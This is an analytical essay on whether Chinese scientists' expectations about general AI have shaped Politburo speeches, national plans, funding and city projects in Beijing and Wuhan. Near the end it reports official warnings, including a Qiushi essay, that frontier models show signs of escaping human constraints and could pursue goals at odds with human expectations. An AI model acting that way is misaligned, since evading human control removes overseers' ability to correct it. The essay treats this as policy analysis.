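The report by Xinhua, the state news agency, has one sentence on Zheng's talk. It says he "gave an explanatory lecture on this topic and put forth suggestions for work", in the translation published as CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Nearly all the rest is Xi's speech. Xi called for self-reliance, especially in advanced chips and basic software, and for practical uses of AI. He wanted companies to lead innovation together with universities and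 research institutes, and AI to change the way scientists work. The report doesn't mention general AI or large language models.

The translation in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* leaves out a sentence from the accompanying Chinese text, in which Xi said that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. Someone who wants scientists to look beyond large models could read "basic theory" as support. But Xi had made a similar complaint about basic research in 2018, so he probably did not get it from Zheng.

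### Why him, and why then?

Webster and Loke's *Forum* collects eight specialists' reactions to the session for DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Helen Toner, of CSET, was struck by how little had changed since 2018 despite everything that had happened in AI. She took the choice of Zheng, an "old-school" researcher from outside the booming fields, as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in those fields.

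The ChinaTalk contributor interpreted the same choice differently, because Gao had co-written a paper on the risks of general AI and Zheng had called technology a double-edged sword that had sometimes caused disasters. The contributor compared Xi's lecturers to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, deep-learning pioneers who warn about AI, rather than to Yann LeCun, another pioneer who is far less worried.

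Toner's reading needs less guesswork. Gao's paper came out after his lecture, so it can't be why the organisers chose him, and many Chinese scientists have called technology a double-edged sword. But her reading is also uncertain, because the organisers may have wanted a senior engineer with no company to promote. That would have ruled out many of the people who build large models, such as Tang Jie, who was chief scientist of a company that sells them.

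The timing suggests that events put AI on the agenda. If preparation took at least three months, it probably began in or before January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous. Paul Triolo, another of the specialists, also pointed to DeepSeek and to American limits on chip exports. The ChinaTalk contributor also noted that the session came about two and a half years after ChatGPT, roughly as long as the gap between AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol and the 2018 session. The article dates that match to November 2016, but it took place in March. With the correct date, the gaps are about 31 months for AlphaGo and 29 for ChatGPT, which strengthens the comparison, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

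AI has come up at study sessions since then, but the lecturers were not AI scientists. In November 2025 a law professor lectured on managing the internet, and Xi said that AI and big data brought both new difficulties and new help, according to Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). In January 2026 Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, lectured on future industries. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* also describes that session as a possible signal of the leaders' priorities.

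### Proposals, posts and committees

Zhu can reach national leaders through the CPPCC, the advisory body he joined in 2023. That year he proposed that China treat general AI as the "two bombs, one satellite" of today. The phrase refers to the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite in the 1960s and 1970s. The state assigned many of its best scientists to a few goals and gave them whatever resources it had.

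A CPPCC proposal is an unusually clear record of what a scientist asked for, but poor evidence that anyone listened. The CPPCC has more than 2,000 members, who submit several thousand proposals a year on all kinds of subjects. Ministries have to answer them, but an answer can be just a polite paragraph. Membership also doesn't imply that the leaders want someone's advice about AI in particular, since Zhou Zhonghe, an evolutionary biologist, joined in the same month as Zhu.

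Two years after the proposal, Kristy Loke, one of the DigiChina specialists, thought the government had chosen to make data and computing power more widely available instead of giving the key resources to a few champions of general AI. Xi does keep praising the "new whole-of-nation system", an updated version of the method behind the bomb programme. But he was already praising it before 2023, so Zhu may have picked a comparison he knew the leaders liked.

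Zhu has had more visible success with the city of Beijing. According to BIGAI's brochure, the city's 2024 government work report mentions TongTong, the institute's simulated little girl, while Zhu gives the year as 2025. Both probably mean the report presented in January 2025, since each January's report reviews the previous year and TongTong won its prize at a forum in April 2024. The mention shows that the officials who help fund the institute were pleased with it, but it isn't evidence of the Politburo's views.

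Xue Lan has much better access than Zhu. He is a professor at Tsinghua with a background in engineering and public policy, and he has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. He is also a counsellor of the State Council and one of seven members of a national expert committee on AI governance, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). Counsellors advise the government mostly in private, so the post shows that Xue can send his opinions to the top, but not what they are or who reads them.

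Xue's public opinions don't always match what the government does. In March 2024 an audience member in Beijing asked whether China could combine its existing computing resources to support major breakthroughs in AI. Xue thought this might have been possible under the old planned economy but would be very difficult now. Bit Wise points out that the National Data Administration was already working on a national computing network, which is supposed to let users draw on computing power anywhere, as they draw electricity from a grid. A year later Xi told the Politburo that China must make overall plans for computing infrastructure. Xue may have been right about the difficulty, or he may have meant something more ambitious than the network.

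### Two cases with a text to compare

Engineers probably influenced the 2017 AI plan more than any lecturer has influenced AI policy since. In 2016 Pan Yunhe, a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, published a proposal for what he called AI 2.0. He proposed five research directions: learning from big data, combining different media such as text and pictures, pooling the intelligence of many people online, joining human and machine intelligence, and building autonomous machines. All five are among the research priorities in the plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017.

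There doesn't seem to be a public record of who wrote which passage. But the same five categories appearing within about a year is far better evidence of a link than a single shared phrase, because two groups would be unlikely to divide up AI the same way independently. Zheng also contributed, as lead author of a 2017 paper on combining human and machine intelligence. By the time he addressed the Politburo eight years later, his field had long been official policy. None of the five categories is general AI as such.

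China's legislature also holds lectures for its leaders. On 26 April 2024 Sun Ninghui, an expert on computer systems and a member of the Academy of Engineering, spoke to the standing committee of the National People's Congress about AI and "intelligent computing". The legislature published the text of his lecture. He described four frontiers of research: models that combine language with pictures and sound, video generation, embodied AI, and AI for scientific discovery.

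Huang could point to the first two of those frontiers, Zhu to the third and Zhou to the fourth. A policymaker who had listened carefully would have learned what excited AI researchers, but would have had little reason to favour one institute's route over another's. The strategy Sun proposed had different aims, which don't require general AI. The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership’s In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China’s AI Strategy* (2024) sums them up as developing the real economy and overcoming American restrictions on technology.

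Sun's advice also agrees well with what Xi told the Politburo about practical uses and self-reliance almost exactly a year later, in the 2025 session, but both were probably expressing a view already common among Chinese officials and engineers. Similarly, Xi's remark about AI changing the way scientists work closely resembles Zhou's speeches, but Sun had made the same point in 2024, and *People's Daily* was writing about AI and "paradigm shifts" a month before the session.

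### From scientists' warnings to Xi's speeches

The view whose path to China's leaders is best documented is that AI could be dangerous on a large scale. Its leading Chinese advocates are Gao, Xue and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Yao and Xue have taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

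| Date | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Gao, Huang and colleagues | General AI brings security risks, including loss of control |
| September 2021 | The expert committee on AI governance | AI should always be under human control |
| March 2024 | The dialogue in Beijing | There should be "red lines" that AI must not cross |
| September 2024 | The dialogue in Venice | AI safety is a "global public good" |
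| April 2025 | Xi, to the Politburo | AI's risks are "unprecedented", and AI can be an "international public good" |
| January 2026 | Xi, to the Politburo | Officials should prepare for technology getting out of control |
| July 2026 | Xi, in Shanghai | AI must always be under human control, and China provides international public goods |

Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, told the DigiChina forum that Xi's "public good" wording was "directly borrowed" from scientists' international statements like the one in Venice. The wording could plausibly have reached Xi through Xue, who was in the group that wrote the Venice statement and had earlier been the lead author of a report that used the same idea.

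But the scientists called AI safety a public good, while Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, in a passage about helping poorer countries build up their technology. In economics, a public good is something that everyone can use at once and nobody can easily be kept from using, such as clean air. AI safety fits this definition quite well, because if one laboratory prevents a dangerous system from escaping, people everywhere are safer, including those who paid nothing. The ChinaTalk contributor also distinguishes between AI safety and AI itself, and points out that Xi said "international" (国际) where the scientists said "global" (全球). Xinhua's English report translated Xi's word as "global", which may have made the two phrases look more alike than they are.

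Xi's wording also has an older source. In his report to the Party congress in October 2022, nearly two years before Venice, he used the same Chinese phrase, 国际公共产品 ("international public good"), for the Belt and Road, China's programme of building ports, railways and power stations abroad. Kevin Neville, another contributor to the forum, also thought the phrase fitted China's wider diplomacy. Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 supports this. In Xinhua's full text, he describes China as a provider of international public goods in AI and promises 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 of them. The phrase almost certainly came from his own diplomatic vocabulary, though a scientist could still have suggested using it for AI.

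The evidence that scientists influence China's leaders is stronger on risk. China's leadership first called AI's risks unprecedented at the 2025 session, according to Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The official report of the session gave safety a paragraph, while such reports usually give it a sentence or two. Xi asked for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Two months earlier, at a summit in Paris, a new Chinese AI safety association had circulated documents proposing early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

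Wagner and Zhou nevertheless thought that Xi was amplifying an existing policy rather than changing it. Similar mechanisms had already appeared in AI ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the national emergency plan, which the government had revised in February 2025. Xi also named no particular technology or danger. The word "unprecedented" is partly stylistic, because he paired the risks with "unprecedented" opportunities. The Chinese text balances the two with slightly different words, roughly "never had before" for the opportunities and "never met before" for the risks.

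The expert committee on which Xue sits said in its 2021 guidelines that AI should always be under human control. Xi used almost exactly the same Chinese sentence in Shanghai nearly five years later. This is probably the closest match between an advisory group's wording and Xi's own on AI. It suggests the committee's influence more than Xue's personally, though many officials could have repeated the sentence in between. It also suggests that working through official committees, though slow, is more effective than a famous scientist's warning, because the committee's text was already a government document when Xi's speechwriters needed one.

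The warnings could also have come from abroad. Bit Wise notes that Chinese media quickly translate interviews with people like Bengio and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, so an official in Beijing could have read about the danger of losing control of AI without hearing from Yao, Xue or Gao.

The main evidence that Xi favours Yao is a letter of high praise that Xi sent him in 2024, on the twentieth anniversary of Yao's return to teach in China. The ChinaTalk contributor counts this among the signs that Xi respects scientists who worry about AI. But Yao is famous in China for training computer scientists, and the anniversary was about his teaching, so Xi could have written the letter without having an opinion on AI risk.

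The scientists also differ in what they fear. At the March 2024 event Xue talked mainly about misuse. He wanted to encourage open-source models because, he argued, people who intend harm will always find a way, and he asked for a system to stop anyone who abuses the technology. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, suggested that 10% or 15% of AI research spending go to safety because AI might lead to human extinction. He had heard at a closed meeting that the figure for nuclear power equipment is 95%. Zhu, by contrast, thinks companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

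Xi has voiced some of Xue's concern and a little of Zhang's in his speeches. In January 2026 he listed technology getting out of control as one of several new risks, along with ethical failures and the misuse of data. In July he went further, saying that measures against loss of control must keep up as the technology advances. He also asked how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think, which is the closest he came to discussing general AI in these speeches.

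## Whose expectations appear in policy and spending

The three main routes to general AI need different kinds of government support. Zhu Songchun's route needs long-term funding for cognitive architectures, simulators and methods that learn from little data. Huang Tiejun's needs a few very large computing clusters and much more data, and Zhou Bowen's needs scientific models and automated laboratories. A government that didn't much care about general AI would set targets for how many factories, hospitals and phones use existing AI.

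Some of these signs are ambiguous, since any country with an AI industry needs computing power and most of China's AI scientists want robots. The best evidence is wording or spending that matches one scientist's views but not the others', and that appeared after he began to argue for it.

### What the documents call for

*Tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean human-level AI or merely AI with many uses, so the surrounding words matter:

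| Text | Words about general AI | Likelier meaning |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, July 2017 | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 ("data-driven general AI mathematical models and theories") | A research goal, undefined |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | 重视通用人工智能发展 ("attach importance to the development of general AI") | Probably large models such as ChatGPT |
| *People's Daily*, 2023 | 通用人工智能又称强人工智能 ("general AI, also known as strong AI") | A mixture of both |
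| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | None | |
| Government work report, March 2026 | None | |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI") | Something that doesn't exist yet |

The 2017 phrase comes from a list of research topics on big data (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Because it concerns mathematical theory, it probably uses the term as scientists do, but the plan gives it no budget or date. It also doesn't match Zhu, who was still in Los Angeles then and complains that data drives today's models.

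Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, finds a second reference to general AI in the same plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". But generalisation (泛化) is an ordinary machine learning term for a system's ability to handle examples it didn't see in training. A spam filter that catches new spam generalises well, but it isn't general AI.

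The Politburo's line came from a meeting on the economy, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In early 2025, ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a believer, who thinks China is racing to build general AI, and a sceptic. The sceptic argues that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI, citing a *People's Daily* article that explained the line a couple of months after the meeting by contrasting general AI with specialised AI. Chan (2026) quotes the same article in *Does China care about AGI?* and reaches the same conclusion.

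The article is less clear than they suggest. It describes a system that combines text, images and speech and applies past experience to new tasks, which sounds like the multimodal models companies were then building. But it also equates general AI with strong AI and says it can generalise "like a person", which points to human-level AI. The writer seems to have used the same term for the products of 2023 and for the scientists' long-term goal.

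The five-year plan is the most important of these texts because it guides officials until 2030. The legislature passed it on 12 March 2026. It promises "extraordinary measures" in AI and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, but that is true only if the 2017 phrase doesn't count as a mention of AGI.

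In a DigiChina forum on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan translates the plan's term as "general-purpose AI". The plan's next sentence seems to support her, because it uses the same adjective, 通用, for general-purpose large models, as opposed to models for a single industry. But those models are already on sale, and the plan calls for companies to develop and use them now. The general AI in the previous sentence is probably more ambitious, because the plan calls for exploring paths to it. Costigan partly agrees, since she takes "pathways" to mean that the goal is some years away.

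The plan doesn't choose a path to general AI. Just before the twelve characters on general AI, it encourages work on multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and collective intelligence. Huang could cite multimodal models as support for his approach, and Zhu could cite agents and embodied AI for his. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. About one in fifty of those mentions is of general AI.

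Another passage in the plan may have more effect on the choice of route. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, points out in the same forum that the plan gives leading companies "greater autonomy" to choose technical routes on state-funded projects. Most of China's leading AI companies build large models, so if the government lets them choose, it will mostly support Huang's route, whether or not officials agree with him.

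### Targets for using AI

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, the founding document of AI Plus, is mostly about adoption. It sets targets of over 70% uptake of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Local governments have followed. Chongqing's AI plan, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the 90% target and adds a target for core AI industries to be worth more than 250 billion yuan. China Electronics News (2026), an industry newspaper, describes the core of AI Plus as 以应用为导向, or "application-oriented".

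A phone with a built-in assistant would presumably count towards the 90%. China could therefore meet its main AI target without getting any closer to general AI as either Zhu or Zhou defines it. Johnson nevertheless argues that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". He bases this on the document's references to smart devices, agents and foundation models, but companies were already selling all three.

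AI Plus lists science first among its areas and calls for large scientific models and new AI-driven ways of doing research, which is very close to what Zhou recommends. But he didn't start the policy. The science ministry and the national science foundation launched an "AI for Science" programme in March 2023, before he took over the Shanghai laboratory. He may have helped to keep the idea popular, and his laboratory stands to benefit.

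### Following the money

After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry included general AI in a round of funding, along with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. According to ChinaTalk's sceptic, the goal of the general AI projects was to build data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips that train most large models, by 2025. The sceptic calls this a rounding error compared with American clusters.

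A centre that size could still do serious work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, one of the best Chinese models of late 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours. With 1,024 chips of the same quality, that would take

2,790,000 / 1,024 ≈ 2,725 hours

or just under four months. But that figure leaves out the experiments that come before the final run, and a laboratory with 1,024 chips would have had little capacity for those. The projects look like ordinary support for large models. If Huang's expectations had guided the ministry, it would probably have put the chips together.

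ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, but says that their owners scattered them among many small centres and left a lot of them idle. The sceptic also said in early 2025 that nobody in China was building a cluster of 100,000. That is out of date, since by September 2026 Zhipu's engineers were tuning software for a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips.

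The five-year plan moves slightly towards Huang's position by speeding up work on national computing hubs and calling for officials to study whether to build very large clusters (论证). But most of its computing policy has a different aim. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, told the DigiChina forum that the plan tries to get more out of existing hardware by sending work to underused data centres and stopping local officials from building unnecessary ones. American limits on chip exports explain this policy better than theories of intelligence do.

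ChinaTalk's debate also gives several of the larger sums, which the table compares with Zhipu's later project:

| Source of money | Amount | Main purpose | Link to general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State "megaproject" under the 2017 plan | $300 million | Dozens of small research projects | Slight |
| Third national chip fund | $47 billion | Making chips in China | None stated |
| Bank of China, January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan over five years | The whole AI industry | None stated |
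| Alibaba, early 2025 | 380 billion yuan over three years | Cloud and AI hardware | Its chief executive says AGI is the company's goal |
| Zhipu, September 2026 | About 20 billion yuan | AI that improves itself | Tang Jie calls this a critical pathway to AGI |

The Bank of China's trillion yuan, about $140 billion, appears to support the view that expectations of general AI shape state spending. Zhou co-chaired the launch with a former vice-minister of science and the heads of the bank, China Mobile and Zhipu. The bank's chairman said large models were shaping the global political and economic order and named computing centres as a priority.

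But the money is also for robots, new materials, biological manufacturing and low-flying aircraft. Much of it will be loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, and borrowers have to pay loans back. If the bank lent the whole trillion at one percentage point below the normal rate, borrowers would save 10 billion yuan a year, a much smaller subsidy than the headline figure. A bank also has good reason to avoid projects that may take 20 years or fail, such as research on a new cognitive architecture. Zhou's place at the launch shows that he has access to the people who finance Chinese AI, but the list of purposes doesn't favour AI for science.

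Government purchasing mostly favours Chinese hardware. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, told the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry had proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids. A Chinese server priced at 110,000 yuan would count as 88,000 and beat a foreign one at 100,000. This preference doesn't favour any one of the three scientists' approaches, because all of them could use such a server.

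Zhu's influence is easiest to see in the policies of Beijing, the city that funds his institute. Beijing doesn't seem to have published what it spends on BIGAI or BAAI, but its 2023 measures on general AI describe what it wants to support. The city promised to pool computing power, create open training data and fund research on large models, all of which suits Huang's approach. It also promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", in Johnson's translation, through embodied and brain-inspired systems. These include general agents driven by "value and causality" (价值与因果), the two ideas central to Zhu's design.

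Chan thinks the Beijing measures hardly differ from ordinary support for AI, and he is right about most of them. But they also ask for agents driven by value and causality, which the city wouldn't have done if it only wanted more chatbots. This request is probably the closest match between a government text and the views of one of the three scientists. It suggests that city officials listened to BIGAI or asked it for help with the draft, but we can't infer anything from it about the Politburo.

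Some central government funding also fits Zhu's approach. CSET's study of Wuhan quotes a 2025 guide to general AI projects from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research. In one section, the foundation asks for "humanlike cognitive learning frameworks" in which agents learn by perceiving and interacting. The education ministry has supported a training programme for general AI researchers that Zhu started, according to BIGAI's brochure. Neither is evidence that the central government prefers his approach, because a foundation that makes many small grants can afford to support every approach.

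### A simulated city in Wuhan

Wuhan has gone further than other cities in building on Zhu's ideas. In November 2022, Peking University set up an AI institute in the city's East Lake high-tech zone, with Zhu as chief scientist. CSET reports that the institute's "large-scale social simulator" is based on his concept of embodiment. Zhu described version 1.0 at a forum in October 2024. In March 2025, Chen Shuo, who runs BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, said the simulator builds a virtual society of millions of people.

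City planners could use such a simulator to try out a decision before making it. Suppose they want to close a bridge for repairs. The software would give each simulated resident a home, a job, a way of getting to work and preferences, such as how much they mind walking. It would then run a morning without the bridge. Some residents would leave home earlier and others would take the metro, until it became so crowded that a few went back to their cars. The planners would get an estimate of the delays without closing the bridge. Zhu says this lets social scientists repeat experiments they could never repeat in real life.

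The estimate is only as accurate as the rules the simulated residents follow. If people in Wuhan dislike crowds more than those rules assume, the forecast will be wrong. The best test would be to publish a forecast before a real closure and compare it with what happened, but nobody seems to have done this.

CSET thinks this simulator is meant both to be useful and to lead to general AI, though it could be useful without doing so. In CSET's account, the AI will help manage the city, learn from how people respond and gradually become more general, and China will then introduce the system elsewhere. The developers do want to use it for government, and Zhu mentioned monitoring people's movements as one application. CSET's evidence that the system will become general AI is weaker, because it comes mainly from the developers' own descriptions of their goals.

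CSET also cites the science foundation's guide as confirmation that the state backs the simulator. In the passage CSET quotes, the foundation asks for realistic physical environments where agents can interact. The passage doesn't mention Wuhan or social policy, and it would describe BIGAI's simulated homes equally well.

Wuhan has also supported the other side, through a second institute in the same zone, Wuhan AI Research, which is under the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The two institutions worked with Huawei to build Zidong Taichu, a multimodal large model with a claimed 100 billion parameters. It runs at the city's AI computing centre, which quadrupled its capacity between May 2021 and September 2024. CSET thinks BIGAI's rise and Zhu's influence "almost certainly" helped turn the academy's original plan for Wuhan's industry into a plan for governing the whole city.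 The two projects appeared at the same forum in 2024, but that doesn't show that one changed the other.

The simulator's cost doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't compare Wuhan's spending on the two approaches. The city's interest in Zhu may be partly personal, because he grew up near Ezhou, the next city downriver.

### Strategy or slogan?

Outside analysts disagree about how much general AI matters to China's leaders. Hannas and Chang, of CSET, believe the national government wants general AI, as companies and institutes do. Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, calls general AI a "top-priority project". He argues that the Party sees research and adoption as one strategy, in which useful products bring growth and public support, and breakthroughs give China control of the technology.

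Johnson's best evidence is that governments have created institutions for general AI. He mentions BIGAI and a centre for AGI software that the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in 2024. In April 2025, Shanghai invited work on embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of general AI. The list includes both Zhu's and Zhou's subjects, and officials would have little reason to draw it up if they only wanted to sell more software.

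But Johnson also cites competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui for applications of "general AI". The first, in December 2023, attracted more than 120 companies. Nobody had human-level AI in 2023, so the organisers must have been using the term in its everyday sense. Xi's speeches are also weak evidence. Johnson accepts that Xi didn't use the term in 2018 but argues that Xi's plans "presupposed AGI ambitions". By that standard, almost any ambitious speech about AI would count as support.

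Rinehart (2025) argues the opposite in *China's AI Strategy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute. He says Chinese policymakers care much more about near-term adoption than about general AI, and cites Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo, which the state broadcaster also described as application-oriented. He also quotes a ChinaTalk report on the annual meeting of China's legislature. According to the report, some delegates cheered for a general AI moonshot in 2023, the year Zhu proposed treating general AI like the atomic bomb, but a year later most saw general AI as a distant goal, detached from China's economic reality.

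Rinehart begins with Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asking at a conference in Washington why AI hadn't done more damage to relations between China and America. If Xi believed what American laboratories say about AI transforming the economy, he should find even a small American lead almost intolerable. One answer is that Xi doesn't believe it. Chan suggests another answer, that many people in China expect to catch up quickly even if America gets there first, as they did with electric cars, so a leader could believe in general AI and still be calm about coming second.

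Chan proposes three tests of whether the government is racing. A racing government would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as possible, take over private data centres to concentrate their computing power, and stop companies from giving away their best models. In February 2026 he found that the government was doing none of these. The third test has since become less clear. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that the heads of Chinese laboratories said they faced no pressure to close their models, but that Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of the most advanced ones.

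These are good tests of urgency, but they wouldn't detect a government that expected general AI in 15 or 20 years. It would make sense for such a government to build its own chip industry, train researchers, fund several routes and spread the use of today's AI in the meantime. China is doing all of this. Zhang Yaqin's date of 2039 to 2044 would fit the policy quite well, although there is no evidence that he persuaded anyone.

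Chan also thinks Beijing regards AI as a powerful general technology, like electricity or the internet. Arcesati disagrees. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German research institute MERICS, she says Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. The promise of extraordinary measures partly supports her view, but Chan points out that the targets for devices and agents resemble China's earlier "Internet Plus" programme.

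Chan and Rinehart explain the national targets and the largest spending better than Johnson does. Johnson and CSET are right that parts of the Chinese state pay for research on general AI, especially in Beijing and Wuhan, but they mistakenly treat each of these projects as evidence of a single national plan. A mayor may support a project to gain a famous institute, and a ministry may add general AI, as a fashionable term, to a list that already includes the metaverse.

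### What company founders bring to the leaders

The institute heads also compete with company heads for influence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation. On 20 January 2025 he attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the government's draft work report. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so he was invited before the model drew worldwide attention. In February he was among the business leaders who met Xi.

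Few scientists had as good an opportunity as Liang to influence a report. The finished version promised to continue AI Plus, which was already in the previous year's report, and to support wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. ChinaTalk's sceptic concludes that if Liang went to ask for a push towards general AI, he did not get one.

But Liang may not have asked. He has complained that Chinese investors want quick profits, so he could have talked about money or chips instead. The meeting with Xi also had a broader purpose. Hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD got the best seats, and state media used the occasion to show that the Party supports private business again.

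In early 2026, a few weeks after MiniMax's shares began trading in Hong Kong, its founder, Yan Junjie, also met Premier Li Qiang. Yan has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's retreat across China in the 1930s. For the second year running, a founder who wants to build general AI had met the premier shortly before a work report that didn't mention it. This is modest evidence that access to the premier doesn't change the government's language, at least in its annual reports.

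Founders have more effect through their own companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defines AGI as AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities. He justifies building it by arguing that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most jobs would create the world's largest industry. Alibaba's planned spending of 380 billion yuan comes to about 127 billion a year, compared with 200 billion a year from the Bank of China for the whole industry. Alibaba's spending is much more clearly a bet on general AI than the bank's.

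The state can fund a general AI company even if no official shares its founder's expectations. For example, several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025. They may have wanted a Chinese supplier for government offices, a rising share price or both, but their money also supports Tang Jie's work on general AI.

### The *Qiushi* essay

In late 2026 the Party's own press began to discuss much more powerful AI. On 16 November its theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The term usually means that AI improves itself faster and faster, though jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*,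 notes that some Chinese readers prefer the looser translation "intelligence burst".

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The essay's authority depends on whose views it expresses. *Qiushi* prints Xi's own speeches, which officials have to study, but also articles by officials, scholars and its own staff. Nobody seems to have attributed this essay to Xi or another senior leader, and jacquesthibs says some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Still, the journal's editors would be unlikely to print a warning about human extinction if they thought the leaders would object.

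The essay followed other official warnings. In September, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) says that a government safety framework warns of AI showing a self-accelerating trend. In late September, the foreign ministry said it "respects" President Trump's switch to the term "super intelligence" and "attaches importance" to it (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026), though this polite reply is weak evidence of what officials expect from AI.

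Diplomacy may explain some of the timing. The essay was about global governance and came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI, while China's short account gave few details. Taking the risks seriously in a Party journal that week could have helped present China as a responsible partner.

The expectations in the essay are closer to Huang's than to Zhu's. Huang has called AI that improves itself feasible but uncontrollable, while Zhu thinks talk of AI wiping out humanity helps companies keep their valuations high. But Chinese laboratories were openly discussing self-improvement by then, and Tencent's chief AI scientist described it as "a very plain idea", so the writer could have found the idea elsewhere. The essay didn't call for China to slow down.
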